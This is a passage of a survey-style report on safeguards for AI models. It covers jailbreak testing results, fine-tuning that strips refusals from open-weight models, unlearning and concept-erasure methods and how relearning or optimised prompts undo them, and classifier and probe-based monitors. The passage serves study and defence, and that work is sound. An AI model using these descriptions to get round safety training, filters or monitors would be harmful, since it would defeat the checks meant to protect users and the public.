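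Akram and colleagues applied the methods to Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned it on contaminated data. The combination scored lowest for harmful content on OpenAI's moderation tool (0.315), while Booster alone kept the highest refusal rate (50%). So the best method depends on whether the provider cares more about what the model writes or how often it refuses.

Even that is uncertain, as the researchers acknowledge, because they used ten prompts and ran each version once. In the best result, the model failed to refuse five of the ten requests, which is compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

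### Why open weights make this decisive

Screening the data, or testing the finished model and declining to release it, works only if the provider runs the fine-tuning. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can skip both safeguards and keep trying different data until the refusals disappear. The developer doesn't see these attempts or the requests that follow, and can't take the model back.

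Protection for an open-weight model has to be built into the weights before release, through hardening, filtered pretraining data or unlearning. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones in jailbreak tests.

### Jailbreaks against leading models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models and works with their developers on safeguards. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found one in every system it tested. By then it had tested more than 30 models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

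The safeguards were nevertheless improving. Davies reported that the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. Protection also varied by subject, with safeguards on biological misuse taking 5 hours to break, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably safer, as differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the improvements to developers' work on safeguards.

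In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. A July 2026 test by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found large differences between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack FAR.AI ran, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The estimate for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than $300 each.

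Tests of closed services usually measure the whole product, including its filters, so strong results do not necessarily mean the trained refusals have become more reliable.

### Whether training and filters can reach zero

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (July 2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that combining safety training with a filter cannot eliminate harmful output. They make two main assumptions. The first is that safety training makes harmful answers rarer, but any answer the model could give before training remains possible afterwards. The second is that a filter can consult the model only a limited number of times, *q*, before choosing an answer. They argue that if the model can produce harmful answers to some of the prompts people send, the rate of harmful output stays above some positive number that depends on *q*.

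Part of the argument is that multiplying a positive probability by a positive factor cannot give zero. The rest concerns filters. Much of cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, someone could construct harmful answers that no fast filter can reliably tell from harmless ones. For filters that use only statistical summaries of a model's behaviour, the researchers give a lower limit on harmful output proportional to *d*/*m*, where *d* measures the complexity of the harmful category and *m* is the number of queries.

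The researchers also tested filters on several models, using cybersecurity prompts and prompts from a public set of unsafe requests. The simplest filter sampled up to *q* answers and chose the one that looked least risky.

| Model | Harmful answers, *q* = 1 | *q* = 16 | *q* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
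| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Most of the improvement came by the 16th answer, and no filter brought any model's harm rate to zero. Dutt and colleagues call the remaining rate a harm floor. But the largest model's rate fell by another quarter between 16 and 64 answers, so it had not clearly stopped falling.

Poor filters probably explain much of the plateau. If each of Llama's answers independently had a 42% chance of being harmful, a filter that always recognised a harmless answer would fail only when all 16 were harmful, about once in a million tries. Some prompts are harder than others, so the real figure would be higher, but 28% suggests that the filter often missed harmless answers or that some prompts almost always produced answers graded as harmful. The filter and the grader both relied largely on keywords and similar surface features. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge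 that humans did not check the labels and that the floors are not definitive limits for every system.

The theory doesn't predict these percentages either. A rate can be above zero and still be one in a trillion, and the *d*/*m* limit shrinks as the number of queries grows. The tested filters also had to return one of the model's answers, whereas a commercial filter can block them all. Blocking everything would eliminate harmful output but make the product useless. It is harder to block every harmful answer while keeping the harmless ones, and the cryptographic part of the argument does apply to that problem, at least in specially constructed cases.

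Dutt and colleagues suggest changing what a model can represent or how it reasons, instead of relying on making harmful output less likely and strengthening filters. They do not claim that safe models are impossible.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

Two studies can report very different attack success rates for equally safe models, partly because they test with different prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 randomly chosen harmless examples and tested it on three sets of harmful requests. The attack success rate rose from 11.25% to 25% on the first set and from 9.5% to 15% on the second, but fell from 8.6% to 6.6% on the third. A researcher who used only the third set could have concluded that the fine-tuning made the model slightly safer.

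The figures also measure different things:

| Source | Who or what judges the result | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Share of answers judged harmful |
| Li and colleagues, main tests | Llama Guard 3 | Share of answers judged unsafe |
| Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, disabled units | A model trained as a grader | Average harmfulness from 0 to 1 |
| Dutt and colleagues | Keyword rules | Share of answers labelled harmful |
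| Davies | Expert testers | Time needed to find a jailbreak |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | FAR.AI's testers | Estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak |

A score of 0.23 from Dashtbani and Dmitrienko is an average that could come from many half-useful answers or a few detailed ones, so it doesn't mean that 23% of attacks succeeded. It counts only the most harmful of five answers to each prompt, one from each stage of the attack. At any single stage, Gemma's average was about 0.1.

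An attacker's effort can matter even more than grading. A fixed list of prompts tests only how a model handles those prompts, while an expert with seven hours can learn from each failed attempt and try something else. A model could refuse almost everything on the list and still produce harmful output for the expert within that time.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons across studies, provided the study tests every model with the same prompts, grader and effort. FAR.AI tested its four models under identical conditions, so its ranking is probably more dependable than its dollar figures, because a team with different skills could easily get different figures.

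## Removing knowledge or concepts from a finished model

A developer who finds a dangerous ability in a finished model could filter the training data and retrain from scratch, but this takes a lot of computing and may not work. Retraining Stable Diffusion without most explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). On 4,703 test prompts, the earlier version produced 796 images with exposed body parts and the retrained one still produced 417.

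Developers can also fine-tune a finished model so that it loses one ability and keeps the others. Researchers call this unlearning in text models and concept erasure in image generators. Gandikota and colleagues' method needed only 1,000 small training steps.

### Turning harmful text into noise

As a text model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the model's internal signals. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model to produce useless signals when it reads harmful text. The developer needs a collection of harmful text, a collection of harmless text, and a frozen copy of the original model. The loss has two parts:

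loss = ‖h(harmful) − k·u‖² + α × ‖h(harmless) − h₀(harmless)‖²

Here h is the signal at one layer of the model in training, and h₀ is the signal at the same layer of the frozen copy. The vector u is a random direction, chosen once, and k is a large constant. The first part, the forget loss, pulls the signals for all harmful text towards the same meaningless point. The second part, the retain loss, penalizes any change in the signals for harmless text, and α sets the weight of that penalty.

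Suppose a signal had only two numbers. If harmful text produces (3, 4) and the random target is (−8, 6), the forget loss starts at 11² + 2² = 125. It reaches zero when the text produces (−8, 6), which gives the later layers no information about pathogens.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called CUT that calculates its target direction instead of choosing it at random. CUT gives the frozen model the prompts "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", then subtracts the expert signal from the novice signal. Training pushes the signals for harmful text in the resulting direction, towards the novice.

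CUT lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The harmless text came from Wikipedia, so the retain loss did little to separate ordinary virology from dangerous virology. Harmless text about virology would have separated them better, but the researchers found that training on text so close to the target worked less well, since it could reteach the model the unwanted material. They did not try to remove chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

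Unlearning can also worsen answers to harmless questions that mention the removed subject. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of these methods, a model can learn to produce bad output whenever words from the harmful text appear.

### Breaking the circuit

Circuit breaking uses a similar two-part loss but doesn't need a target. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, found that a random target required a lot of tuning, so they only required the new signals for harmful text to be unlike the old ones:

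rerouting loss = max(0, h·h₀ / (‖h‖ × ‖h₀‖))

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the new signal and the original. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, or orthogonal. If the original signal was (3, 4), the loss starts at 1 and falls to 0 when the new signal is, for example, (4, −3). The maximum stops training from pushing the signal past a right angle, because a signal pointing the opposite way would carry the same information with the sign reversed.

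A retain loss again keeps the signals for harmless text from changing. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts weight to the retain loss until the two count equally. A model that already refuses harmful requests would produce the signals for a refusal, so Zou and colleagues deleted the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone.

This makes circuit breaking a natural fix for refusals that depend on the first few words. When attackers wrote the opening of a harmful answer for Llama-3-8B, it complied 84.9% of the time before circuit breaking and 3.3% afterwards. Across ten tests, nine of them attacks, the average compliance rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of general ability. However, none of these attacks changed the model's weights, and O'Brien and colleagues later undid circuit breaking by fine-tuning on Wikipedia.

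### Removal or hiding

A model that answers questions about pathogens at chance level may have lost the knowledge or only access to it. Li, Pan and colleagues thought they had evidence that the knowledge was gone. An automated attack that broke the original Yi-34B model in fewer than 50 steps produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. Simple classifiers applied to the unlearned model's internal signals could also barely recover the answers.

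Both tests proved too weak. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restores most of its hazardous abilities. Those examples could not have taught the model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights. The survey describes unlearning as little different from refusal training in this respect.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define a fact as removed when the mutual information between the model's final weights and the fact is zero. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning removed that date, the model's weights would differ only by random variation between training runs from those of a model trained and unlearned in a world where the founding year was 1949, so nobody could tell from the weights which world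 a model came from. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can directly check whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them, so Deeb and Roger built an indirect test. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on four fifths of the facts and asked it about the rest. The fine-tuning facts don't reveal the remaining answers, so any the model recovers must have been hidden in its weights.

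Most of the removed knowledge came back after fine-tuning. For RMU and two other removal methods, the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. Some of that accuracy could come from guessing. If the original scored 65% on a four-choice test, a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing and appear to have recovered 38%. Even so, 88% is far more than guessing could explain.

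Many other relearning tests are harder to interpret because they fine-tune on the removed facts themselves, which could teach the model those facts again. *BLADE* (2026), for instance, introduces a method that removed almost every trace of a set of invented facts from a model's answers, but its results worsened after one round of training on those facts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a useful comparison with a model retrained without the facts. The unlearned models relearned the facts faster than the retrained model learned them, which suggests that some trace of the facts had remained. Invented facts may also make unlearning look more effective than it is, since researchers have to add them by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts added this way are easier to remove than those learned in pretraining.

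### Why the knowledge comes back so easily

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the reason fine-tuning can undo unlearning in the internal signals of Llama-3.1-8B. These signals can vary in thousands of directions, but most of the variation is along a few directions that many different texts share. Unlearning mostly changes the signals along those few directions. Later fine-tuning does too, and it often reversed more than 90% of the change that unlearning had made along them.

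Their theory gives an approximate formula for the share of the change that fine-tuning reverses along one direction:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−a × σ² × T)

Here σ² is how much the signals vary along that direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps, and a is a constant. If a × σ² × T is 3 for a dominant direction, the formula gives 95% reversed. The same fine-tuning would reverse only 3% for a direction with a hundredth of the variation. Because the derivation treats the model as approximately linear, the formula is better for explaining the pattern than for predicting exact figures.

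Xiao and colleagues therefore subtract the dominant directions from the signals before calculating the loss, so that training has to work through the minor ones. They call this minor component unlearning (MCU). They combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight corrections instead. The table shows accuracy on questions about cyberattacks, using Deeb and Roger's test, and on MMLU. "Orthogonal signals" uses a loss much like that of circuit breaking.

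| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Orthogonal signals | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| Orthogonal signals with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| Orthogonal signals with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

RMU did worst overall. The model lost 12 points of general knowledge, far more than Zephyr-7B had lost with CUT, and relearning restored nearly all of the cyberattack knowledge. The last method came close to real removal on this test, since its score of 31.6% is not far above guessing. Most of that improvement came from CIR, because adding MCU alone to the orthogonal method only lowered the score after relearning from 55.8% to 52.0%. Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and an attacker with more data or patience could recover more knowledge.

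Removal may be easier to undo in larger models. Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning it took to undo RMU and to undo data filtering, each as a share of the original training. As model size increased, the share fell faster for RMU.

Hidden knowledge is less of a problem in a closed model, because ordinary users can't alter the weights. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved virologists and security researchers. A company that sells fine-tuning could also repeat the unlearning after each customer's training, before deploying the model.

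### Combining circuit breaking with filtered data

O'Brien and colleagues got better results from combining data filtering with circuit breaking because the two methods have different weaknesses. Filtering keeps the model from learning dangerous facts in the first place, so harmless fine-tuning can't bring them back. Circuit breaking makes it harder for the model to use such facts when a prompt supplies them.

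The combination also helped when the prompt contained 16 worked examples of similar questions, which had improved the answers of models with filtering alone. It also resisted direct manipulation of the model's internal signals better, but not fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

### Steering a picture away from a concept

Concept erasure in image generators relies on how a diffusion model follows a prompt. Before each removal of noise, the model predicts which part of the current picture is noise. It makes this prediction twice, once with the prompt and once without. The difference shows which way the prompt pulls the picture, and the program exaggerates it:

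guided prediction = ε(x, t) + g × [ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

Here x is the unfinished picture, t is the step, c is the prompt, ε is the predicted noise, and g is a number above 1. Without this exaggeration, pictures tend to match their prompts only loosely.

Gandikota and colleagues turned the same difference around. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the unwanted concept and no pictures. It fine-tunes the model so that its prediction for that name becomes

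ε_new(x, c, t) ← ε_old(x, t) − η × [ε_old(x, c, t) − ε_old(x, t)]

The predictions on the right come from a frozen copy of the original model, and ε_old(x, t) is its prediction without a prompt. The bracketed term is the change in that prediction when the prompt names the concept. The minus sign reverses this change, and η sets how strongly. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), the loss is the squared difference between the new model's prediction and the target on the right-hand side.

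Suppose one number in the prediction is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "gun". With g at 3, the original model's guided prediction is 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. With η at 1, erasure changes the prediction for "gun" to 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the prediction without a prompt stays the same, the guided prediction becomes 0.2 + 3 × (−0.3) = −0.7, so the prompt "gun" now pushes the picture away from guns.

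The developer also has to choose which weights to change. ESD-x changes only the layers that connect the picture to the words of the prompt. This suits removing an artist's style, because the change affects pictures mainly when the prompt names the artist. ESD-u changes the other layers, which suits removing nudity, because a model can produce nudity even when the user doesn't ask for it.

A higher η erases more but does more damage. *Obliviate* (2026) applies the idea to image generators that build pictures piece by piece instead of removing noise. On one of its three models, stronger settings improved erasure but markedly reduced image quality. Erasing one concept can also damage others. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), Bui, Vu and colleagues reduced this damage by choosing a suitable replacement for each unwanted concept, instead of always steering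 towards a neutral one.

### What remains in the image model

Later tests contradict Gandikota and colleagues' belief that ESD removed concepts permanently and that even users with the weights could not get around it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) erased ten kinds of object and three art styles, then tried to bring them back. In one test, they searched for an artificial input that would make the model draw the concept. In another, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finished the picture. The figures show how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and, in the last column, unrelated concepts.

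| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

UCE calculates new weights directly, without training. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains against them. Gradient ascent trains the model to be worse at the concept. All five methods seem to work when tested with ordinary prompts. The other tests suggest that UCE and ESD-x mostly make the model avoid the concept, while gradient ascent destroys much more of it and also damages unrelated concepts.

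The unfinished pictures are the less demanding test, since the original model has already drawn part of the concept. But no single test is enough. A model altered with another method resisted the inputs found by search well, but it filled in the gap recognisably when Lu and colleagues covered part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

Erased concepts can also return by accident. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned it on four pictures of a dog, as a user might do to make portraits of a pet. When they had used the erasure method ESD, fine-tuning raised the success rate for producing guns from 2% to 24%. Two other common ways of fine-tuning raised it only to 6% and 10%. Prompts optimised to bring the guns back succeeded 20% of the time before fine-tuning on the dog pictures and 51% afterwards, although a second kind of optimised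 prompt became less successful.

The paper's own method, SHACE, leaves 30 of the model's attention heads (units that relate the picture to the prompt) unchanged during erasure. It chooses heads that fine-tuning tends to leave unchanged, so that the erasure doesn't depend on them. After the dog pictures, the success rate was 6%, compared with 34% for the same method with no heads protected. But when 30 randomly chosen heads were protected, the rate was 4%. Choosing the heads carefully helped mainly against optimised prompts, which succeeded 16% of the time with the chosen heads and 42% with random ones.

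Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE and similar methods cannot guarantee protection against someone who fine-tunes on pictures of the erased concept itself. Even after perfect removal, such fine-tuning could teach the model the concept again, as Creţu and colleagues' experiment with an unfamiliar Pokémon character showed.

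## Filters and monitors around the model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check each request and answer and block either one, so it doesn't have to rely only on what the model has learned or unlearned.

An input check examines the request, including any uploaded files, before the main model replies. Another check can monitor the answer as the model writes it and stop it mid-sentence. An output check examines the finished answer, which is especially useful for pictures because they are hard to assess when incomplete. The company can also review the whole account, since a pattern of blocked requests may reveal more than a single one.

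### Matching known images

The simplest check looks for pictures already identified as illegal. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends perceptual hashing, which turns a picture into a short digital fingerprint. The fingerprint records broad visual patterns, so it stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture, whereas an ordinary file checksum changes completely if one pixel changes.

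If each fingerprint has 256 bits, a resized copy might differ from the original in 6 of them, while two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128, because each bit has an even chance of matching. The company picks a limit between these numbers and treats two images as a match if they differ in fewer bits than that. It needs matching software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA or Meta's PDQ, and a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) provides such lists, so the company doesn't need to hold the images.

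According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), some users upload abuse images to ChatGPT and ask for detailed descriptions of them. Detecting these images lets OpenAI stop the model from complying.

ROOST, a nonprofit that builds free safety tools, points out in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that newly made pictures aren't on any list of known material. Image generators produce new pictures constantly, so companies also need classifiers that can assess unfamiliar material.

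### Turning written rules into a classifier

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and a company may have few real ones for a subject like chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generates examples from written rules. The rules form a "constitution", separate from the one that guides Claude's own behaviour, and list both permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, they permit explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

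Anthropic then builds the training data in stages:

1. A model trained only to be helpful writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Automatic tools multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of old ones.
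5. Researchers add harmless requests and answers collected from contractors, to limit false alarms.

When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new data.

Anthropic used this data to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole request. The output classifier predicts after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the answer stops if that score passes a threshold. Early in training, each token's score counts separately. Training then gradually shifts to using the highest score so far, which matches real use, where a single high score ends the answer.

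Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and their best-known results don't all come from the same one. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the prototype (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), for bounties of up to $15,000. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave.

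A model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers about 14% of the time on a sample of the attackers' prompts. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

The later version had a longer list of permitted content and smaller classifiers, and covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts of types not included in its training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This version was much more practical than the earlier one, but the human attackers never tested it.

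### Reading the answer together with the request

A classifier that sees only the answer can misjudge text whose meaning depends on the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) therefore replaced Anthropic's pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in the context of the conversation as the model writes it. The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the older pair.

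To save compute, some developers screen every exchange with a simple check and pass only the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive check. A false alarm from the first check leads to a second look instead of a refusal, so it can be oversensitive without annoying users. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology, where a fast classifier identifies exchanges on the subject and a more compute-intensive model then judges their content.

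In Anthropic's final system, the low-compute check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of internal signals that the main model already produces. On an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe is awkward to train because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin just like a harmless one, so ordinary training would teach the probe to treat both openings as half suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues weight the error at each token by the probe's own score:

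loss = Σ wₜ × errorₜ, where wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(z)

Here zₜ is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens. Suppose a harmful answer has only two scores, −2 at its innocent opening and 3 where the dangerous part begins. The weights are then about 0.7% and 99.3%, so training hardly penalizes the probe for the low score at the opening. In a harmless answer, the same formula puts most of the weight on any high score, which discourages false alarms.

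The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Cost is relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
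| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. If the older pair of classifiers added about 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, as Sharma and colleagues reported, the final system would add less than 1%. In a month-long background test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

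Most of the drop in refusals probably came from changes other than the new design. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05%, compared with the earlier 0.38%, but their own version of the older pair already had a rate of 0.073%. A low average can also hide problems in particular fields, such as the more noticeable rise in false alarms that Sharma and colleagues saw on chemistry questions.

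The gain in robustness is also uncertain. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the older pair's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, but outside experts found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

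### A model that reads the policy

A trained classifier has its rules built into its weights, so changing a rule usually requires retraining on new examples. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that instead take their rules from a written policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer supplies the policy with the text to be judged, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving its verdict. A game company could forbid discussion of cheating one week and allow it the next by editing the policy.

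The gpt-oss-safeguard models are based on an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI trained the tool with reinforcement learning to label content according to policies, rewarding consistent judgments. New OpenAI models often launch with stricter policies and more computing power for applying them.

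OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives F1 scores on two public moderation tests. The F1 score combines the share of flagged items that are actually harmful with the share of all harmful items found.

| Model | ToxicChat | OpenAI's 2022 moderation test |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 76.7% | 80.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 79.3% | 82.9% |
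| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 81.0% | 79.8% |

The extra training raised scores by two or three points, and the smaller model did as well as the larger one. But OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat both. Reasoning through a policy also takes time and computing power. This approach therefore suits rules that change often, or cases that a faster filter has already flagged.

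A filter also depends on a well-written policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), published with ready-made policies for protecting teenagers on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, says that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad goals into precise rules. Vague rules can leave gaps or block far too much.

### Rare harm and false alarms

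When harmful conversations are rarer, a larger share of a filter's alarms are false. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, are harmful. A filter that detects 99% of the harmful ones finds 990. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations are harmful. Human reviewers would need about 3,400 hours to check them all at two minutes each.

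If half the conversations in a test set were harmful, 99.9% of the same filter's alarms would be correct. ROOST points out this gap between test sets and real traffic because a company that uses the test result to decide how many reviewers it needs will hire far too few.

A second check makes the workload manageable. If it keeps 99% of the true cases and only 1% of the false ones, about 980 true cases and 1,000 false ones remain. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier were less related than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining a probe with a classifier worked well.

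Companies should not ban everyone whose conversation sets off an alarm. In the example, banning users after every first-stage alarm would punish about 100 innocent users for each guilty one.

### The child-abuse detector of November 2026

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (16 November 2026) announced a new image classifier for abuse material that is not on any list of known material. OpenAI developed it with help from NCMEC and offers it free to vetted organisations. The classifier also separately signals whether an image may be AI-generated.

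OpenAI estimated that its free tool for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A flagged image would therefore be nearly twice as likely to be abusive (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9).

Early users of the classifier reported different measures of its results. At fal, which hosts generative models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence alarms as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Neither figure shows how much abuse the classifier missed.

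OpenAI also published a model card, a document describing how a model was built and how well it performs. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point to a serious disparity in it. The classifier caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are representative, the classifier is much more likely to miss abuse of Black children.

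Rodriguez and colleagues still praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, because developers of rival tools publish nothing comparable and their tools may be no better. Camille François, who co-wrote the article, works with ROOST, OpenAI's partner in the launch, but the unflattering figures come from OpenAI itself. ROOST says the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not yet tested it on video.

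Testing the generators themselves is even harder. OpenAI notes that American law forbids developers from using even simulated abuse material to probe a model for weaknesses, so they can't test these safeguards by attacking them, as they do for other harms.

### When a single message misleads

A user might write about wanting to hurt a neighbour and then ask when that neighbour gets home from work. A filter that checks each message separately would miss the connection, because the question is ordinary on its own. A filter strict enough to flag every such question would overwhelm its operators with false alarms.

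OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes how the company updated its policies and training so that ChatGPT takes earlier warning signs in the same conversation into account. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about remarks in earlier conversations that bear on a serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, not to personalise its answers.

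OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited, unspecified time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much of the past to include and how long ChatGPT should take the note into account. With the notes as context, ChatGPT may calm the situation, withhold details or point the user towards help.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations it had designed for the purpose. The table shows the reported improvement in how often the model gave the intended safe response. The figures for separate conversations are from GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time.

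| Where the warning signs appear | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across separate conversations | 39% | 52% |

These gains are hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no starting rates and doesn't say whether the percentages are relative. If the model had responded safely 40% of the time, a 50% relative improvement would raise that rate to 60%, while a gain of 50 percentage points would raise it to 90%. The tests suggest that context helps in hard cases, but they can't measure how often ChatGPT still misses a warning in ordinary use.

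In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to someone who had done nothing wrong. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes.

Such notes might also help detect someone who gathers a dangerous procedure piece by piece in separate conversations, a risk that safe-completion training does not eliminate. For now they cover only self-harm and violence towards others, but OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

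### What reviewers do with an alarm

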